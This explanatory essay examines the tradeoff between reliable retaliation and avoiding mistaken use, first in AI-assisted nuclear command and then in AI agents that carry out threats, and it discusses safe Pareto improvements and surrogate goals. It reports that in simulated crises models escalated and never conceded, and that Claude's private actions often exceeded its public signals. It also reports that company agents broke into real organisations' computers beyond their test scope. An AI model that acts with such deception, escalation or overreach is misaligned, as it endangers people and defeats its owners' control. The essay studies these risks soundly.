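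Some companies sell forecasts of what an opponent will do next. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that a system from Rhombus, a contractor to the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got about 25,000 right, or 78 per cent. An overall score like this is weak evidence of how well a system predicts rare events. If a system were right 78 per cent of the time whether or not an attack was coming, and one suspicious episode in 1,000 was a real attack, only about one alarm in 280 would be genuine.

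Rhombus says it helped calm a dispute between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The magazine describes actual contracts, but its concern that such forecasts will lead to pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces is speculative.

AI could also help a state find its rival's hidden weapons. Kimball warns that states which lose confidence in their ability to retaliate may strike first in a crisis or build more weapons. On Feaver's account of command and control, these states would also have a stronger reason to give local commanders the ability to fire. An American system for tracking mobile missiles could therefore make another country's weapons more vulnerable to unauthorised use. ChinaTalk treats tracking submarines through "transparent" oceans as a future capability.

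Maintenance involves much less conflict between the two demands. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predicting when equipment will fail among the most promising uses, along with planning. Replacing a part before it breaks makes a weapon more likely to work without making it easier to launch.

Planning software is riskier if it is used during an attack. Kimball describes proposals for algorithms that would give a president a list of possible responses. The list could help the president respond in time, and perhaps choose a smaller strike than the standard plan calls for. But a president is unlikely to order a response that isn't on the list.

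AI might find a route for an order through a damaged communications network, which would serve the always requirement. It could also help an enemy deceive the people sending or receiving the order. Dnes.bg's *How Could Fake Videos Lead to the End of the World?*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article by Erin Dumbacher, describes a fake 2022 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to lay down their arms. A fake video can't supply the codes that authenticate a launch order, but it could mislead the leader authorized to give one.

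Scharre and Depp identify NC3 cybersecurity as an area where AI work continues. Catching intruders helps with both demands, since an intruder might block a genuine order or forge one. But defensive software that automatically disconnected a suspicious link during a crisis could cut off a loyal commander, who might take the silence as a sign of a decapitation strike. An enemy might even provoke the disconnection deliberately.

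### When a summary makes the decision

Suppose satellites detect several heat sources. Software groups the readings into tracks, labels the tracks as missiles and estimates their targets. It reports a probable attack, with 94 per cent confidence and 12 minutes to impact. Another program suggests three responses. The president picks one, and officers authenticate the order and turn their keys.

A human still selects the targets and authorises the strike, as the Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" requires. But by then the software has already discarded the doubtful readings and the alternative explanations, and the president has no time to recover them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control is if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if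 events move too fast for them to do without AI.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice over other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in their 1999 paper *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always accurate, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time.

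Students in a laboratory have little at stake, and warning officers have far more training, so these rates may not apply to a command post. Later evidence suggests that experience with AI affects how much people trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A head of government who uses AI but has never studied its failures could well be in the group that tended to trust it too much.

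Officers can cancel the benefit of a more accurate warning system by trusting it too much. In a hypothetical example, an old system falsely reports an attack in 50 of every 10,000 doubtful signals. Its officers check every report and wrongly accept one in ten of the false ones, so they pass five false warnings to the president. A new system makes only ten false reports per 10,000 signals, but its officers accept 65 per cent of its reports without checking, and wrongly accept one in ten of the false reports they do check. They pass almost seven false warnings to the president.

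Officers could avoid this by distrusting every report, but they would then reject some genuine warnings too.

### Does AI give leaders more time?

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability by giving leaders better information and more time to decide. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he thinks AI could greatly improve warning and detection. He would exclude AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp see both opportunities and risks.

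AI could give the president more time to decide whether to launch. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. If officers needed six minutes to assess the warning and software cut this to two, the president would have four more minutes to consult advisers or wait for data from a second sensor. The extra time would reduce the risk of mistaken use without making retaliation less certain.

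But leaders may not necessarily use the minutes they gain to deliberate. Commanders might plan to launch sooner, and a rival who expected this might speed up its own forces. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate launch to a machine, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Kimball quotes a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that combining many sources into one picture may hide errors and create "false confidence" in it.

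The optimists are most convincing about software that sorts sensor data, because engineers can train it and test its accuracy on thousands of real rocket launches and harmless objects. The critics are more convincing about software that judges an enemy's intentions or recommends a response. No two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so there are no real cases to show how accurate such advice would be.

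### Safeguards and their limits

Kimball proposes that states physically separate AI used for warning from the systems that launch weapons. Pravda.Ru describes a version in which data could reach the command centre only through one-way links, with a human operator in between. This would be a strong barrier against a launch by a machine, but the links could still carry a false summary that misleads the president. According to a War on the Rocks article, ruling out a machine takeover "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches".

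He would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, before or during a war. Governments would first have to agree on which planning software counts as AI, and then they would have the same verification problem they have with their existing promises.

As a procedural remedy, one officer could judge the original sensor data before seeing the software's conclusion. This would preserve an independent check but use up some of the minutes the software had saved. It would also become harder as the volume of data grew beyond what a person could read.

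Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well a nuclear system prevents accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central. Williams thinks AI may invalidate all three assumptions. Reviewers also need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations, but most people who build advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review can also go out of date as soon as someone retrains the software, and a secret review does little to reassure a rival.

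Even the best reviewers can learn only so much from testing. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. A war game can show that officers trust a program too readily, but not how often they would do so with real missiles on the way.

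Formal verification offers more certainty about narrower questions. Engineers write an exact mathematical description of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. For example, they might prove that a message-handling program never accepts an order without a valid code and never rejects one that has a valid code and arrives intact. That would serve both demands, though the proof would not cover a stolen code or a broken antenna.

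The method works much less well for the software that interprets warnings, because nobody can define mathematically every pattern of sensor readings that would indicate a missile attack. Engineers can prove more limited properties of some AI systems, such as that a slight change in a reading will not change the label the software gives it. But a proof that a system meets its specification doesn't protect against what the specification omits. In 1960, such a proof would not have stopped the Greenland radar from mistaking the rising moon for a missile attack if the specification had left out the moon.

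## How does the same tradeoff arise when AI agents carry out threats?

A government or company could have an AI agent carry out a non-nuclear threat. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software or machines. A trade ministry might tell one to freeze a firm's payments if the firm ships banned goods. A military command might tell one to disable the computers behind a cyber attack or fire on boats that cross a line at sea. In each case the owner has announced a punishment, and the agent decides whether a violation has happened and acts on its decision.

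The always requirement means that the agent must punish every real violation, even if the violator pleads, offers a deal or threatens something worse in return. The never requirement means that it must not punish anyone because of an error, because someone has deceived it, or because it has interpreted its instructions too broadly. Punishing an innocent firm on false data corresponds to mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, and exceeding the agent's instructions corresponds to unauthorised use.

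The owner could require a person to approve each punishment. That would prevent some wrongful punishments, but violators might hope the person would relent or respond too slowly.

### Automatic cyber responses

Cyber defence already raises this problem. Feaver and Geers compared it with nuclear predelegation and found that in both cases attacks are fast, they often use new methods, and few political leaders understand the technology. Speed is an even greater problem in cyber defence, because an attack may do its damage before anyone has collected evidence, while nuclear commanders would usually have had some time to think. They therefore suggest that the closest counterpart to Eisenhower's instructions may be automated authority, under which software responds without waiting for a commander.

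They see little difficulty in automating purely defensive measures. Software can isolate an infected computer or discard hostile traffic without knowing who is responsible for the attack, and system administrators already have the authority to do both.

Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. A ballistic missile can be traced to its launch site, but most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer that the attacker has abandoned. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could attack one through the other's computers. An AI agent that struck back at the apparent source would be following its orders exactly while doing what the third country wanted.

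Feaver and Geers would authorise some active responses in advance. If blocking the attack failed and it threatened grave harm, US Cyber Command could stop the hostile process on the attacking machine and leave its other processes running. It would shut down the whole machine only as a last resort, since the machine might also serve a hospital. Significant retaliation would require positive identification of the attacker. They would more readily automate actions that would do less harm if taken by mistake. They had used similar reasoning to defend nuclear predelegation for air defence.

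They also argue that cyber attacks do not pose the always-never dilemma, because they do not threaten a country's existence. A government that will survive an attack can punish it later. Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked its nuclear programme.

This is a good reason not to automate cyber retaliation, but it may not stop governments from doing so. In 2017 Feaver and Geers expected an aggressive counterattack to need careful planning and a lot of human work, so nobody would have to authorise it in advance. AI agents that can break into networks by themselves remove much of the need for that work.

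### When both sides retaliate

Automated punishment is more dangerous when both sides use it. Suppose two agents enforce an agreement between their owners by checking in each round whether the other side has complied. Neither side cheats, but each agent independently misreads cooperation as a violation in 1 per cent of rounds, and an agent that sees a violation retaliates forever.

Peace lasts through one round if neither agent makes a mistake, which has probability 0.99², or about 0.98. The probability that it lasts through 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The owners can probably expect several years of peace if a round takes a month, but the agreement will probably collapse in less than two minutes if a round takes a second.

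The agents could wait for two successive signals before retaliating. The chance of two false signals in a row is about 1 in 10,000 for any given pair of rounds, so peace would last 100 rounds with a probability of about 0.98. But a single real violation would go unpunished, so an owner who knew the rule could cheat in every other round and face retaliation only if the other agent misread one of the honest rounds in between. The chance of avoiding retaliation this way for 100 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

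Missed violations also weaken the two-signal rule more than a one-signal rule. If an agent overlooked one real violation in ten, it would see both of two successive violations 81 per cent of the time. It would see at least one, which is enough for the one-signal rule, 99 per cent of the time.

Another option is to punish for a limited time. If each agent retaliated for five rounds after one signal and then started afresh, false alarms would cause about two conflicts in every 100 rounds, but the two sides would be at peace in about 91 per cent of rounds. This works only if the punished agent recognises the retaliation as punishment. If it counts the retaliation as a new violation, one misreading can lead to endless retaliation.

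### Racing to commit

An owner who wants a threat to be as frightening as possible has a reason to make the AI agent unable to relent. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is concerned about such agents. Jesse Clifton set out the group's broader research agenda on conflict and cooperation in 2020.

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described the resulting danger as a commitment race. An agent that commits first to a hard demand can leave others with a choice between yielding and fighting. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully. Schelling's drivers are likewise tempted to be the first to throw away the steering wheel, but computers could decide far faster.

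In the Center's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they learn that together they have claimed 120 per cent.

Racing to commit first makes a clash more likely. Suppose two AIs each commit at a random moment within the same hour, and verification takes six minutes. They clash if they commit within six minutes of each other, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If fear of coming second leads both to commit within the first ten minutes, the probability rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent.

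Faster verification would help, but what the agents learn from it also matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, agents that could check each other's decision-making code might find aggressive commitments more attractive, because others would believe them. They could also verify cooperative commitments the same way.

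### Commitments that depend on each other

A conditional commitment binds an agent only if the other side makes a matching one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe a known solution for players who act through programs. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both do this, neither can gain by switching programs.

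The threat to defect is fully automatic, but a false signal about the other player's behaviour cannot trigger it, because the program checks only the other player's code. This would ease the tradeoff considerably if each side could see the other's program, knew that it really controlled the other agent, and wrote its own in exactly the same way. An owner can check a short program like this, but nobody can yet predict a large language model's decisions by examining the billions of numbers that make it up.

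The two sides also have to agree on what to cooperate about, which is easy in the prisoner's dilemma but hard when each side expects to win a dispute.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this harder problem with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil. Each appoints a representative, who can either send an army to claim the desert or only defend the country's existing territory. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

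| | Bobbesia sends its army | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland sends its army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The representatives could also leave their armies at home and send only a leader to claim the desert. They never choose this, because a country with an army would defeat a country without one.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off, no matter how the representatives would have bargained under the original instructions. Here the two countries order their representatives to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were a war worth −3 to each side. The representatives now face a game with the same structure, so they should make the same demands as before. Where they would have fought a war, two unarmed leaders now both claim the desert,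 an outcome actually worth 1 to each country.

Neither country needs to predict how the representatives will bargain. If each sent an army a quarter of the time, as the game's symmetric equilibrium implies, war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The gain would be larger if war were more likely.

For an agent that carries out threats, this approach would leave "always" as strong as before and make violations of "never" less harmful. The agent would be just as firm and make just as many mistakes, but a mistake would no longer cause a war.

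The approach depends on several assumptions. Each country's instruction must bind its representative and apply only if the other country gives a matching one, since a country that sent an army against an unarmed neighbour would gain 5 and the neighbour would lose 5. The representatives must ignore options that are always worse for them. They must also treat a harmless clash as seriously as a real war, even if they know it is harmless.

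*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments, such as disarmament, whose breach the other side can detect by watching what happens, without access to anyone's code. These commitments are easier to arrange than ones that require such access, but the victim may learn of a breach too late.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the idea to the game of chicken. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have committed in advance to what they will actually do for each pair of answers. In one version, each driver loses 9 in a crash. If both write "dare", they crash five times in 12 and otherwise both swerve, which cuts each driver's average loss from 9 to 2.

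A driver who was willing to swerve before the agreement should still be willing to swerve, even though the possible loss from daring is now smaller. The other outcomes improve as well, through payments between the drivers and an extra option that one of them would not normally use. The agreement halves every payoff and then adds 2.5, so the gains and losses from daring keep the same proportions.

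Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common than under earlier methods. But it also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, since payments let them argue about how to divide the gains. Two agents in a commitment race could therefore end up fighting because they disagree about which improvement to use.

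DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe a different method in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). The agents use programs that work out what their original strategies would do against each other and, if those strategies would clash, replace the result with a better one. For example, two agents whose talks had failed might simulate a war and abide by the simulated outcome instead of fighting.

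One objection is that agents will demand more once conflict does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its opponent joins the scheme. The opponent would still need a way to check what the agent would have demanded if the opponent had not joined, and the Center considers this an open problem.

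An owner could also rule out such schemes by accident. In the Center's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against other dangers. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a goal that might limit the fighting.

### Goals that absorb threats

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement that protects the target of a threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's company unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob instructs the AI agent that handles such matters for him to dislike Alice burning $100 as much as it dislikes the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work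 as the original, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because the agent responds to both in the same way. Bob could encourage her to choose it by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if she suspects that the agent is only pretending to care about burned money, she will threaten the advertisements instead.

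Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a policy. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often. A prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better.

A three-step procedure did almost as well. In separate conversations, the model first decided whether a message threatened the surrogate goal, then rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version. Separating the steps matters because a model that can see the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in.

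The researchers also checked whether the methods changed how the models treated burned money when there was no threat. Across 1,216 such situations, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for the plain prompt when the model could not reason before answering.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old by the time the paper appeared. Newer models would probably follow the policy more reliably. It is less clear how the policy would work outside the test. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real agent might negotiate, call the police or retaliate. The experiment also did not test whether anyone making threats would trust the agent to behave as it did.

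### Language models in simulated crises

These schemes assume that agents pursue their instructions consistently. Simulated crises give some evidence of how language models behave. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Companies have long since replaced the models tested in both studies.

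In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

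Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
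| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 came close to failing both demands. Without a deadline, it usually held back even when losing, and its opponents learned they could push it around. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne also attributes GPT-5.2's other all-out war to an accident, though some of his footnotes describe both as choices. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

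The contrast in GPT-5.2's results is based on only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed.

When Claude chose a middle-level action, 70 per cent of the time it was more aggressive than the one Claude had publicly announced. A government that had announced a limited punishment would not want its agent to exceed it. But Payne had set no such limit, and Claude was playing to win.

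The most worrying result for automated threats is that no model ever chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved some concession. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. If the other 75 per cent count as failed threats, a firm threat in Schelling's model would be worth making only if the threatener would lose less than a third as much by carrying it out as it would gain from success. A threat prevents harm only if its target can back down, so two such agents would probably carry out many of their threats.

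The models also exploited their own accidents. After one unintended escalation, Gemini's opponent believed Gemini was more reckless than it was, and Gemini planned to use that belief. A human leader might have tried to explain the accident. An agent would have to do the same if its owner wanted to avoid punishing people by mistake.

Some of this behaviour came from the script. Payne told the models that one leader was unpredictable and, in one scenario, that an opportunity might not come again. He gave neither side a standing order to punish a specific violation, so the games tested the models' own judgement, not their ability to carry out a fixed policy. An agent with a narrow mandate might behave quite differently.

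Researchers are extending this kind of test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. The Center on Long-Term Risk has suggested using Payne's simulation to test whether models make rash commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement.

### Agents that exceed their mandate

There is also evidence from outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. According to press reports, OpenAI later shelved a planned model release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

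None of these agents was carrying out a threat, but an agent that attacks systems outside the limits of a test might also punish people it was not authorised to punish. Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly, which contributed to some of the break-ins. Those cases resemble mistaken use at least as much as unauthorised use.

Owners can rely less on an agent's obedience if they limit what it can do. They could give it only the passwords it needs for permitted actions, and keep the means of serious retaliation behind a code that a person must supply. This would work much like a PAL and have a similar weakness, because an agent good at breaking into computers might find a way around it.

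### Reversible threats and identical copies

Many threats an AI agent might carry out are much less dangerous than a nuclear strike because the owner can undo them. A ministry that froze the wrong firm's payments could release them within an hour and pay compensation. That makes a quick response to a single signal more acceptable. This does not apply to an agent that fires on a boat, or to a freeze that lasts long enough to bankrupt the firm.

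Owners can also estimate an agent's error rate from frequent use. If an agent judged 3,000 cases without a wrongful punishment, its owner could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 0.1 per cent. An agent that handled 1,000 cases a day would reach that number in three days, whereas evidence about nuclear accidents builds up over decades. But someone would have to establish the truth in each case, and the result would apply only to similar cases. An opponent trying to deceive the agent would look for cases the owner had not tested.

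The comparison is less reassuring if many agents are copies of one model. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of punishing someone wrongly on a given day. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so each day, and almost never more than 25. If they all fail for the same reason, nothing will go wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all 1,000 will err. The average number of errors is the same, but 1,000 simultaneous mistakes are much harder to reverse, especially if the victims have agents that retaliate.

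Shared causes of failure also weaken the rule that requires two successive signals. Suppose that half of all misreadings in the earlier example recur in the next round because the same model receives the same kind of misleading evidence. The probability that peace survives 100 rounds then falls from about 0.98 to about 0.37. Using a second copy of the model to check the first would have the same problem. A model from another company might make different errors, but the two companies may have trained their models on much of the same text.

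An owner could instead cap the total number of punishments the copies may carry out in an hour. This would limit the damage from a shared error before someone noticed it. But an opponent who knew the cap could use it up with small violations and then commit a large one.
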